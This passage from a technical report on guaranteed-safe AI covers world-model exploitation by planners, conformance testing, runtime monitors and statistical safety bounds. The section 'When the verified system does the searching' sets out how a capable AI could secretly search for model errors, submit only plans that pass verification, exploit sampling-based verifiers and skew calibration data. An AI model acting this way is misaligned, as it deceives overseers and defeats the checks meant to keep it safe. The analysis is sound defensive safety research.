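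Selection creates a bias even when harmful plans have no advantage. If all candidate plans are equally good and the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking of 100 plans will seem about 2.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9 points better. If the plans also differ in real quality, with the same spread as the errors, on average half of the winner's lead over the average plan is real and half is error. A larger search therefore finds better plans but also produces larger overestimates.

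One way to limit the danger is to draw a plan at random from the top-scoring 1% of approved plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Even if all ten harmful plans are in that 1%, the chance of picking one is about one in 1,000. This is the rule from the section on model error, with *C* = 100. The calculation assumes that the candidates come from a source that doesn't favour plans the model gets wrong.

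### Keeping the policy away from the errors

In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ibarz, Tan and colleagues describe model exploitation as a well-known problem in their robotics projects. In one project, robots planned how to push and pick up objects by predicting video of the result, and planners that exploited errors in the model performed inconsistently. The researchers say several tools reduce the problem in practice, but they don't measure how much each one helps.

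They recommend training on a broad range of states and actions. Where that isn't possible, they keep retraining the model on recordings of the latest policy, as Gupta and Hwang do. This turns exploited errors into training data, but the model can learn from each failure only after it happens. They also restrict the search to actions similar to the recorded ones, which worked particularly well for models fitted to few trajectories.

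A pessimistic method allows unfamiliar actions but makes them less attractive. It can do this by replacing the predicted reward *r* with *r* − λ*u*, where *u* is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, often the disagreement within an ensemble, and λ sets the weight given to uncertainty. With λ = 1, a plan with a predicted reward of 110 and an uncertainty of 20 scores 90, while one with a predicted reward of 100 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 98 and is preferred. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three well-known pessimistic methods. MOPO subtracts a penalty for disagreement, MOReL ends a predicted trajectory once uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty explicitly. According to the paper, all three give up some ability to generalise in exchange for robustness.

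If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's overestimate, the penalised score never exceeds the real one, however long the optimiser searches. A penalty that is large enough only on average doesn't guarantee this, because the optimiser will favour plans whose penalty is too small. A penalty based on disagreement between ensemble members is also close to zero when they all make the same error, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

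In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) measured how much pessimism can reduce performance. They added a small uncertainty penalty after training to two existing planners for simulated robots, TD-MPC2 and BMPC. The table gives average scores on three groups of tasks, where higher is better.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
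| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

Almost all of the largest drop comes from one task, Reach, where TD-MPC2's score fell from 5,037 to 399. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The scores measure reward, so they show how much caution reduces reward but not how much harm it prevents.

Planning only a few steps ahead gives errors less time to build up, and replanning after every action corrects the plan with new observations. Ibarz and colleagues found both effective. The default planner in *Dream-MPC* looks three steps ahead. When Spieler and Behnke lengthened the horizon or optimised each plan for more rounds, performance fell on some tasks, and they suspect an inaccurate model was the cause.

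A planner with a short horizon can also miss harm that comes later. A car travelling at 20 m/s that plans one second ahead considers only the next 20 m, so it doesn't account for a wall 40 m away, even though it may need all 40 m to stop. Planners often add a learned estimate of the value of what happens after the horizon, but this estimate can be too high as well. Spieler and Behnke cite a finding that TD-MPC2 overestimates such values.

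### Repairing the model from preferences

RENEW tries to correct the errors that a policy could exploit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues start from the observation that people quickly notice when a simulated object passes through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the correct behaviour themselves. The model generates several possible outcomes, and a judge picks the most realistic. If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an outcome σ, the method assumes that the judge prefers σ to σ′ with probability

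1 / (1 + *e*^(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ))).

Training then changes the model to make the judge's recorded choices as likely as possible. The judge has to compare attempts by how realistic they are rather than how successful. In a maze, a judge who picks the more successful attempt might choose one that reaches the exit by going through a wall, and training on that choice would reinforce the error.

RENEW mostly queries states where an ensemble's predictions differ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this against querying states chosen at random, using 1,600 comparisons for each method. The table shows the percentage of maze moves whose outcome the model predicted correctly.

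| Maze | Before repair | Random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons on random states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. But comparisons are a poor substitute for recordings. In two of four games, models trained from scratch on a million comparisons were about as accurate as those trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

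A program that knew the true outcomes acted as the judge in these experiments, and no people took part. The researchers measured prediction error but didn't test whether a policy could still exploit the repaired model. In the largest maze, the model still predicted about one move in twenty wrongly, and a planner may need only one false gap in a wall to exploit it.

RENEW is also likely to miss errors that the whole ensemble shares, because it selects queries based on disagreement within the ensemble. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations of physics. A video of a car braking at 6 m/s² on a wet road would probably look realistic to most people, even if the real car could manage only 4.5 m/s².

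### A task where the predictions held up

Spieler and Behnke also looked directly for exploitation and found little. They combined their planner with Dreamer, a method that trains a policy on trajectories predicted by a world model, and tested it on Acrobot Swingup, in which a simulated two-part pendulum must swing upright. They trained three agents and compared predicted and actual total rewards in ten test episodes for each. The average differences were quite small, even though this version had no uncertainty penalty. They think the prediction horizon was short enough to keep the differences small, and that replanning at every step may have compensated for inaccuracies.

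The training procedure probably helped too. The agent kept acting in the real simulator, and the model learned from the new recordings, so an exploited error could soon appear in the training data. The planner also did little searching at each decision, improving five action sequences by one step each. This took 75 evaluations of the model, compared with 120,000 for an older planner in the same tests. The method's average score on the task was only 147 out of 1,000, so the comparison provides little evidence about plans with very high predicted scores. Spieler and Behnke add that their models of other tasks may be less accurate.

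The result shows that optimising inside an imperfect model need not lead to a large overestimate. Its size depends on which model errors the search can reach, how hard the optimiser searches, and whether real data correct the model during optimisation.

### The exploitability theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines whether a model can be wrong without ever leading someone to choose the worse of two policies. It considers decision problems with finitely many states and actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and every state and action has a reward. The value *J*(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ*ᵗ*. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count less.

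Let *J* be the value in the real world and *Ĵ* the value in the model. The real and modelled transition rules are exploitable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, for which

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π).

In other words, π′ scores higher than π in the model, although π is better in reality. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, and colleagues published a parallel definition of reward hacking in 2022. Their version keeps the world fixed and compares two reward functions.

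The main theorem is that the two transition rules are exploitable on any policy set containing an open subset, unless the real world or the model gives every policy the same value, or both rank all policies identically. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, and all policies that differ from it only slightly. The set of all policies that choose actions by fixed probabilities in each state meets this condition. The theorem still applies if the search is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

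The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. At each policy, *J* and *Ĵ* each have a direction of steepest improvement. If these directions differ, some small change raises *Ĵ* and lowers *J*, so the model wrongly ranks the policies before and after it. Avoiding such errors requires the two directions to coincide at every policy in the open subset where both exist. The paper shows that *J* and *Ĵ* must then rank all policies identically, because both are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so what holds in a small region extends to the whole space.

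The theorem has weaker implications for safety than the paper's title suggests. It proves that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that an optimiser will find the pair or that the difference in their values matters. The proof uses two almost identical policies, whose values may differ by a tiny amount.

A model can rank policies correctly and still produce a false safety certificate. Suppose a car needs 44.4 m to stop on a wet road, but the model predicts 33.3 m. If the policies differ only in how far from the wall they start braking, the model ranks them correctly, because braking earlier leaves more room both in the model and on the road. The model's error is therefore not exploitable by these policies, but a proof that relies on the model still certifies braking at 40 m, and the real car hits the wall.

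The theorem doesn't cover finite lists of policies. The paper leaves open which conditions would allow a model to rank such a list differently from the world without reversing a preference. It gives an example with three policies where this is impossible, but the example is harmless because every model ranks the policies correctly. Whatever the transition rule, one policy earns the full reward, one earns nothing and the third falls in between. The definition doesn't apply when engineers verify a single finished controller, because they have no second policy to compare it with.

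### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a weaker kind of exploitation. The model and the world are ε-exploitable if they disagree about two policies and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count, is no greater than

*H*(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

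The model error δ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. With a tolerance of ε = 1, the formula simplifies to *H* = 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing the error by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore increases the allowed effective horizon by a factor of about nine, from 11 to 101.

The paper proves that the bound can't be improved, using an example that we can picture as a machine with two buttons. The machine earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. In reality, button A is harmless and button B breaks the machine with 1% probability per press, but the model swaps the two, so the model error is 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A is worth 11 and always pressing B is worth 10, so the model's value for each policy is off by 1, exactly the permitted tolerance. At a horizon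 of 100, the true values are 100 and about 50.

At the horizon of 11, the formula classifies this model as safe, but a policy that follows it keeps pressing the button that can break the machine. The machine has a 63% chance of breaking within 100 presses, and that chance approaches 100% as the presses continue. Discounting gives later breakdowns little weight, so a safety specification would need to limit the probability of a breakdown directly.

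The formula is also unhelpful for many surrogates in control. If the plant and the surrogate each give a single next state, δ is 1 whenever the two states differ, even by a millimetre. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is only 2. The bound on error growth from the earlier section suits these models better because it depends on the distance between the states.

### Worst-case proofs and optimisers

A proof that covers a set of possible model errors can still hold when an optimiser chooses the policy, because it doesn't rely on one transition rule. A policy's certified value is the lowest value it achieves on any plant within the error set. If the real plant is within the set, the optimiser can't find a policy whose real value is below its certified value. It may still choose a suboptimal policy, since certified values can rank policies wrongly, but this reduces performance, not safety. *Imperfect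 World Models are Exploitable* places such worst-case methods in a separate tradition, which aims to bound a policy's value rather than preserve rankings.

This argument requires the error set to be valid at every state and action the chosen policy can reach. If it is invalid for one state-action pair in a thousand, a typical policy may never reach such a pair, but optimisation will favour policies that do if this leads to a high score. Knuth and colleagues avoid this problem by constraining the planner to the region where the error set is valid.

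The probability that an error set holds can also be misleading when an optimiser chooses among many certificates. If 1,000 policies each have a certificate with a 1% chance of being false, about ten will be false. Since false certificates overstate safety, an optimiser that looks for the best certified result tends to choose one of them. To prevent this, engineers need a 99% probability that the error set holds for all 1,000 policies at once. Knuth and colleagues' guarantee has this form, because its 93% probability applies jointly to all plans that meet the planner's constraints. Hashemi and colleagues' bound covers only the controller used for calibration, not one that an optimiser picks afterwards.

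### When the verified system does the searching

The optimisers described so far are simple programs. A guaranteed-safe AI system would have to check plans from a much more capable AI, which may know the world model and may also write the proofs.

Some of this risk already has experimental support. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which had only 1,088 parameters and was found by trial-and-error search, made the fireballs vanish, so exploitation doesn't require intelligence or any intention to deceive. Access to a model can also speed up a search. Spieler and Behnke's planner computes how each action affects the predicted score and adjusts the actions accordingly, which takes 15 evaluations of the model per decision, compared with 9,216 for the standard planner. It also scored higher than the standard planner when it started from a good policy. However, it was searching for high scores, not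 errors, and its access to the model did not produce a large overestimate on Acrobot Swingup.

Neither experiment tests a system that understands how its model differs from the world, so the concern about such systems rests on argument. In the example with a million plans, a randomly chosen plan had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and an optimiser had to search to find one of the ten harmful plans. An AI that knew why the model missed those plans could write one directly. The rate at which the model misses harmful plans in tests would then be almost useless for judging the next plan it receives.

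An AI with its own copy of the world model could test plans privately and submit only one that passes verification. Engineers might not notice that it had searched for errors in the model, because they would not see the long series of rejections that could have warned them. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but a capable AI might reconstruct parts of it from earlier approvals or from the scientific knowledge used to build it.

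Whether an AI would exploit errors in the world model depends partly on what its training rewards. An AI that has to succeed in the real world has a reason to avoid plans that work only in the model, and greater capability could make it better at recognising them. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no such reason because it was trained entirely inside the model. But training on real results would still favour a harmful plan if it achieves the AI's goal faster in the real world and the model misses only the harm.

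A correct proof checker tests every step against fixed rules, so even a malicious AI that writes its own proofs can't get it to accept an invalid one. The AI can still choose which valid theorem to prove, including one about a plan for which the model is wrong. It has more room for manipulation when the verifier relies on samples or numerical approximations. Hu and colleagues, for example, estimate one of their bounds by sampling, and a capable AI could look for a controller whose worst case lies between the samples.

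A worst-case proof covers a deceptive plan as well as an honest one, as long as the error set holds wherever the plan can lead. But the AI may be able to distort the error set if it also collects the data used to estimate it. A policy that stays out of an area leaves no recordings of the model's errors there, and one that behaves gently during calibration can make the errors look smaller than they will be later. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing the test conditions themselves and collecting the data with a separate controller, if they can create those conditions safely.

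## Checking a learned model against the physical system

Engineers have to run the real plant to find out whether it stays inside the error set. They do this before a proof to decide how large the set must be, and again afterwards to look for mistakes. They can also use the recordings to retrain the model.

### Replaying a counterexample

When a proof fails, some verifiers return a counterexample, a trajectory on which the loop appears to reach an unsafe state. Over-approximation can produce a spurious trajectory, so engineers can check it by simulating the model from the same starting state. If the modelled car hits the wall in simulation too, they need the physical car to find out whether the danger is real. They can put up a foam wall, start the car in the same state and feed it the same actions. If the car hits the foam, the controller has to change. If it stops in time, the model may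 be too pessimistic, and engineers can use the recording to help retrain it.

A controller may still be unsafe even if the car stops in time during a test. Suppose the engineers assume a braking rate between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s², and the counterexample is a crash in which the car starts braking 35 m from an obstacle at the lowest permitted rate and needs 36.4 m to stop. In the test, the car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 33.3 m. The counterexample is still valid, because the car would crash if it braked at 5.5 m/s². To dismiss it, the engineers have to recreate the worst permitted conditions, for example with worn tyres and a full load, or show that those conditions can't occur.

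Replaying fixed actions tests only the plant model. Letting the controller choose its own actions tests the whole loop, including the sensors. Cao and Bansal's hardware runs combined the two, with a robot arm following recorded actions until a safety filter intervened.

### A verified racing car that crashed

After a successful proof, engineers can run the verified controller on the real plant and see whether it behaves as predicted. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) did this with a one-tenth-scale car that drives through hallways. A neural network steers the car using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. For the plant model, Ivanov and colleagues wrote equations for the car's motion rather than using a neural surrogate. They fitted the equations' constants to the real car and calculated each LiDAR reading from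 the car's position and the walls.

The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of a hallway and drives for seven seconds, rounding a right-angled bend. The verifier had to prove that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall. A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 beams, but the verifier could handle only about 40, so most of the controllers used 21. Of the twelve controllers with 21 beams, the verifier proved seven safe, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one.

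Ivanov and colleagues then ran each of the twelve controllers in a real hallway, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table gives the combined results.

| Controllers | Crashes with surfaces covered | Crashes in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that passed verification | 6 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| Five that didn't | 5 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

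The crashes came from LiDAR errors. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the LiDAR detects nothing in that direction. The proof assumed that every reading was geometrically correct, so it didn't cover these runs. Sensor errors need a separate error set. One for the car's next state would not have helped, because the car may have moved exactly as predicted for the steering it received.

The crash rate depended much more on the training method than on whether a controller had passed verification, which made little difference. In the unmodified hallway, the six controllers trained with an algorithm called DDPG crashed in 38 of 60 runs, and the six trained with another, TD3, crashed in 6 of 60. Two of the DDPG controllers had passed verification, yet they crashed in 18 of their 20 runs. To verify these two, Ivanov and colleagues had to divide the starting strip into pieces 2 mm wide, while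 5 mm was enough for the verified TD3 controllers. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network may be less robust to changes in its input, which is consistent with how often these two controllers crashed despite passing.

The test was also more lenient than the proved property, which required 30 cm of clearance. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, so some of the "safe" runs may have violated the property too.

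After the physical tests showed what was wrong with the model, Ivanov and colleagues simulated the failure by removing five beams at random near the bend. Four controllers they tested this way completed between 24% and 83% of simulated runs safely, and the pattern was similar to that of the real crashes. None of the four could have been proved safe on a model that included the missing beams. The team also tried to train a controller that could cope with missing beams, but the algorithms they used didn't produce one, so they had no controller they could verify on a corrected model.

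### Enlarging the error set until it contains the recordings

Conformance testing uses recordings to set the size of the error set. A model conforms to a set of recordings if it can produce every one of them. Engineers keep the model's central prediction and enlarge the error set until the model conforms. Suppose the model predicts a braking rate of 6 m/s², and four tests give 6.2, 5.8, 5.6 and 4.5. The smallest interval that is centred on 6 and contains all four results runs from 4.5 to 7.5 m/s². As before, this interval is too wide to prove that the car stops within 40 m.

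With several sources of error the calculation is harder, because a large sensor error can explain the same recording as a small disturbance that grows over time. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, solve it as a linear program. Let α be the list of unknown sizes, for example of the errors in the starting state, the action and the sensor reading. Let *d* be the difference between a recording and the model's central prediction. The program chooses α to

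minimise γ·α, so that every recording has some β with |β| ≤ α and *d* = *M*β.

Here β is a list of individual errors that would explain the recording, and the matrix *M* describes how those errors affect the measurements. The weights γ measure how much each error enlarges the reachable set, so the program selects the explanation that gives the smallest reachable sets. Because *M* comes from a linear approximation of the model, Lützow and colleagues add another error term so that the original nonlinear model can also produce every recording.

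The right way to check a model against a recording depends on what engineers want to prove. Reachset conformance checks separately whether each measurement lies in the model's reachable set at that time. This is enough for proving that the plant never enters an unsafe region, since such a proof uses only those sets. Proving properties of whole sequences requires trace conformance, which means that the model can reproduce the recording from start to finish. Lützow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pendulum at rest that receives a single push to the left or right. The push moves it to the angle −*a* or *a*, and it's still there one step later, so the reachable set is {−*a*, *a*} at both times. Reachset conformance therefore accepts a recording that jumps from *a* to −*a*, although the model can't produce it. On a simulated pendulum, the models that Lützow and colleagues fitted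 for reachset conformance didn't reproduce any new recording as a whole.

A model that contains every old recording can still miss the next one. Lützow and colleagues show that if such a model has *k* sizes fitted to *n* independent recordings, it contains a new recording with an average probability of at least 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1). They tested this on measurements from a large six-joint industrial robot. With 200 recordings and seven sizes, the guaranteed level is 96.5%, and the measured share of new recordings that the model contained came within about one percentage point of it.

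That is a good result for a real machine, but the claim is narrow. Each recording was a half-second window drawn at random from the same 34 trajectories, so the guarantee covers more such windows but not, for instance, a new task. Lützow and colleagues say that it fails when operating conditions change. They used the robot's equations of motion as the central model. A surrogate built from smooth units would also meet their mathematical requirements, but they didn't test one. Steep functions could be a problem, because the robot's friction term already made the bound on the linear approximation's error grow without limit in some cases.

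Robots that touch things are harder to model because their dynamics change abruptly on contact. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) therefore allow for uncertainty in this change as well as in the motion before and after it. They fitted such models to two robots and report that this substantially reduces the testing that industrial applications need.

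### When one controller supplies all the data

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, show how a conformant model can lead to an unstable robot. They recorded a real six-joint arm for about 33 minutes under a controller they had tuned by hand. They took a sample every 4 milliseconds and treated each one as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 test cases per joint. They used six linear models of different complexity. For each model, a program computed the error set and a new controller together, making the reachable tracking error as small as possible while ensuring that the error set contained all the recordings.

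The two simplest models described only the arm's motion and left out the delay between the computer and the motors. The controllers designed with them reacted so strongly that the real arm became unstable. After Liu and colleagues added the new recordings, the error sets were so large that the program found no feasible controller for any joint. The most detailed model included the delay and led to much gentler controllers. At the first joint, the gain that corrects position errors was about 27 times higher with the simplest model than with the most detailed one.

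This is the delay problem from the section on error bounds, now on a real machine. Liu and colleagues say it arose because reachset conformance doesn't guarantee that a plant is stable when its model is, and because the original recordings didn't excite the relevant behaviour. They add that deliberately provoking unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the loop from identification for control until the measurements from a new run lie inside the model's reachable sets. With the most detailed model, this took one round at every joint. But a validation run that doesn't contradict the model is much weaker evidence than a proof for all trajectories.

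### Generated camera images

A controller that steers by camera needs a model of what the camera will see. Nobody can write down every image a camera could take of a real runway, so some researchers train an image generator to stand in for the camera. Its inputs are the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that represent everything else that affects the image, such as the weather. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes these inputs and returns an action, and ordinary verifiers can analyse it.

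*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes a learned model of the images from a wing-mounted camera that guides an aircraft as it taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. Earlier researchers had reduced the camera's colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale and trained a generator to produce these smaller images. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because it was easier to verify. Two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent all variation in the surroundings. The verifier checks every image the smaller network can produce within these limits. The proof doesn't cover snow on the runway or another aircraft if the network can't produce images of them.

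Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) acknowledge in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. They present the method as a way to go beyond simulation and testing, and they make the calculation more precise by analysing several steps of the loop as one large network. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. For an emergency braking system with 24 times as many image values, the older method couldn't prove any state safe, while theirs could analyse sets of states. The added precision removes false alarms, but the proof still covers the same generated images.

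ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues approximate the combined generator and controller with simpler linear models, then add enough uncertainty to cover everything the two networks do. The word "conformant" can mislead here, because these models conform to the generator, not the camera. A check against the camera would need photographs taken at known positions, and no generator will match every pixel of a photograph.

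This aircraft's controller estimates two numbers from the image, the distance from the centre line and the heading, and calculates the steering angle from them. Engineers could drive along the runway in different weather, measure the errors in these estimates, and use the measurements as an error set. They would then have to bound two errors instead of errors in 128 pixels, although the bound would hold only for conditions like those they had tested.

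### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose a controller fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

For small *n* the exact bound is slightly lower. Two of Ivanov and colleagues' verified controllers completed all ten runs in the covered hallway, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%. In the unmodified hallway, each crashed once in ten runs.

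Engineers need about three million runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. At seven seconds each, those runs take 243 days of nonstop driving. A single failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and if the engineers then change the controller, they have to restart the count from zero.

The formula can give a misleading failure rate when test cases aren't independent or conditions change. For Liu and colleagues' 497,880 test cases, it would give a rate below about six in a million, yet some of the controllers they designed from these recordings made the arm unstable. Test cases that begin 4 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so they aren't independent, and the new controllers changed the conditions.

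Fitting an error set to the recordings increases the number of recordings needed. Lützow and colleagues also derive a bound that holds with a chosen confidence. It reduces to the 3/*n* rule when the set has one size to fit, but with five sizes it rises to about 9.2/*n* at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of one in a million then takes about nine million independent recordings.

Engineers can learn more from each run if they measure how far the plant deviates from the prediction instead of only counting crashes. With a braking rate between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s², the car should stop after 30.8 to 36.4 m. A single stop after 38 m would refute the error set assumed in the proof, even if the car hit nothing. Because even a thousand measurements inside the range wouldn't prove the error set, engineers who need very low failure rates also need a physical reason why the error can't be larger, such as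 a limit on how much tyres can wear between inspections.

### When a test could cause the harm

A model of a patient with type 1 diabetes predicts how blood glucose responds to insulin, and an automatic pump can use these predictions to choose the dose. If a verifier finds a dose that leads to dangerously low glucose in the model, doctors can't test that dose on the patient to check whether the model is right.

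Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked such models against physiology instead. More insulin should lower glucose if everything else stays the same. For a network *m* with insulin dose *u* and other inputs *x*, this means *m*(*x*, *u*′) ≤ *m*(*x*, *u*) whenever *u*′ > *u*. They used a verifier to test this rule over whole ranges of inputs. Networks trained in the standard way violated it, although they predicted the data accurately. As with the data centre's cooling records, a likely reason is that patients take more insulin when they eat or when their glucose is already high. Kushner and colleagues also trained networks that obey the rule, with little loss of accuracy.

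This kind of check needs no experiment on a patient and covers inputs that no patient has ever had, but it can only find errors that contradict something already known. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, but the model predicts a drop of 20. The model passes the check because it correctly predicts that insulin lowers glucose, yet a pump that relies on it would give two and a half times the right dose.

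Engineers can also replay a dangerous plan in a second simulator. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, the value of the result depends on whether the second simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions in which that system will be used. A second network trained on the same recordings may share the first one's errors. A simulator built from physical equations is more independent, and its developers can state the assumptions under which it is valid.

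Staged deployment lets real use replace some tests. Engineers begin where a wrong prediction does little harm and extend the system's use as recordings accumulate. If the car starts braking 80 m from the wall, braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to stop it. After a winter of such stops, the recordings will probably include the wet road's deceleration of 4.5 m/s², and the engineers can decide how much closer to the wall the car may start braking.

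The 3/*n* rule limits how fast the stages can grow. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the next 1,000 runs could produce about three failures, and a stage of 10,000 runs about thirty. Engineers should begin a stage only if they can accept that many failures. This rules out staged deployment when a failure could cause harm that spreads beyond the stage, such as an epidemic.

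### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor keeps checking the model after deployment. At each step it compares the measured state with the predicted one, and if the difference lies outside the error set, it hands control to a fallback, such as an emergency stop. If the sensors are accurate and the monitor has not triggered the fallback, the plant has so far behaved as the proof assumed.

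Suppose the car on the wet road begins to brake at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall. The error set allows braking rates down to 5.5 m/s², but the real rate is 4.5 m/s², so after *t* seconds the car is *t* m/s faster than the error set allows. The speedometer can be off by up to 0.5 m/s, so to avoid false alarms, the monitor raises an alarm only when the measured speed is more than 0.5 m/s too high. If the speedometer reads 0.5 m/s low, this takes one second. By then the car is travelling at 15.5 m/s with 22.25 m left, and it would have to brake at 5.4 m/s² to stop in time. The ordinary brakes can't do that on this road, so the alarm is correct but useless unless the fallback is stronger than they are. With a speedometer that can be off by 1 m/s, the alarm may come after two seconds, and the car would then have to brake at 6.7 m/s².

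A monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch while the fallback can still prevent irreversible harm. Engineers can sometimes arrange this. If the car starts a one-second brake test 65 m from the wall, the alarm comes with 47 m left. By then the car is moving at 15.5 m/s and needs 27 m to stop on the wet road, so its ordinary brakes are enough.

The fallback needs its own safety argument. It takes over just after the model has turned out to be wrong, so the argument can't rely on the same error set. Stopping a robot arm is often safe under very weak assumptions. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying under conditions the model predicted badly.

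Delays make the condition harder to meet. Insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours after an injection. If a pump has given too much, a glucose monitor may show nothing unusual at first. When the reading falls, switching off the pump doesn't remove the insulin already in the body. An alarm that only stops the pump can therefore come too late, and the patient also needs sugar to counteract the dose.

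## How guaranteed-safe AI proposals allow for a wrong world model

A guaranteed-safe AI system may have to act in situations that nobody can test beforehand, so its developers can't rely on physical tests to find every error in the world model. The proposals therefore build allowances for these errors into the guarantee. Each allowance replaces the demand for a perfect model with a weaker assumption, and control engineers have already worked with most of these assumptions.

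### A small chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest way to allow for errors in the world model. If a verifier has proved that a policy is safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

To derive this, let *Aₜ* be the event that the model is right at step *t*. If it is right at every step, the real system does what the model predicts, and the proof applies. The probability of that is

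P(*A*₁) · P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) · … · P(*Aₙ* | *A*₁, …, *Aₙ*₋₁).

Each factor is the probability that the model is right at one step, given that it was right at all earlier steps. If every factor is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The condition "given that it was right at all earlier steps" matters. Suppose a hidden fault is certain to occur exactly once in 10,000 steps and is equally likely at each of them. The probability of an error at any particular step is 0.0001, and the formula would promise at least a 37% chance of a run without errors. The real chance is zero, because a fault that hasn't occurred by step 9,999 is certain to occur at the last step. Engineers who know only the overall probability at each step have to add these probabilities up, which gives the weaker bound 1 − *n*ε. For 10,000 steps the two bounds are:

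| ε | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − *n*ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 99% |

The bounds differ widely only when both are too low to be of much use.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a wrong prediction. If every inexact prediction counted, a surrogate would be wrong at almost every step and the formula would guarantee nothing. With an error set, a prediction is wrong only if its one-step error falls outside the set, because the proof covers every error inside it. The 58% calculated earlier for a box of three standard deviations over 100 predictions is an example of this formula. For a model that predicts probabilities, ε can be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state.

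The formula doesn't reduce the testing needed. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need three million independent steps without an error to show that ε is at most 0.000001. That is 300 runs of 10,000 steps, and 300 runs without an error would show, without the formula, that a run is free of errors with 99% probability. If successive steps resemble each other, as Liu and colleagues' samples did, counting steps instead of runs overstates the evidence.

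Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI during operation and handing control to a trustworthy backup if the world model proves inaccurate. Suppose the backup prevents harm after at least 99% of errors and then stops the system. The chance of an error that leads to harm falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 per step, and the guarantee for 10,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Engineers would have to measure the backup's success rate in situations where the model is wrong, and they may not know what those situations are.

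Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. With ε = 0.0001, a period of 100 steps is safe with 99% probability. But over a hundred such periods, or 10,000 steps, the guarantee again drops to 37% unless engineers use new observations to improve the model between periods.

### When the policy changes

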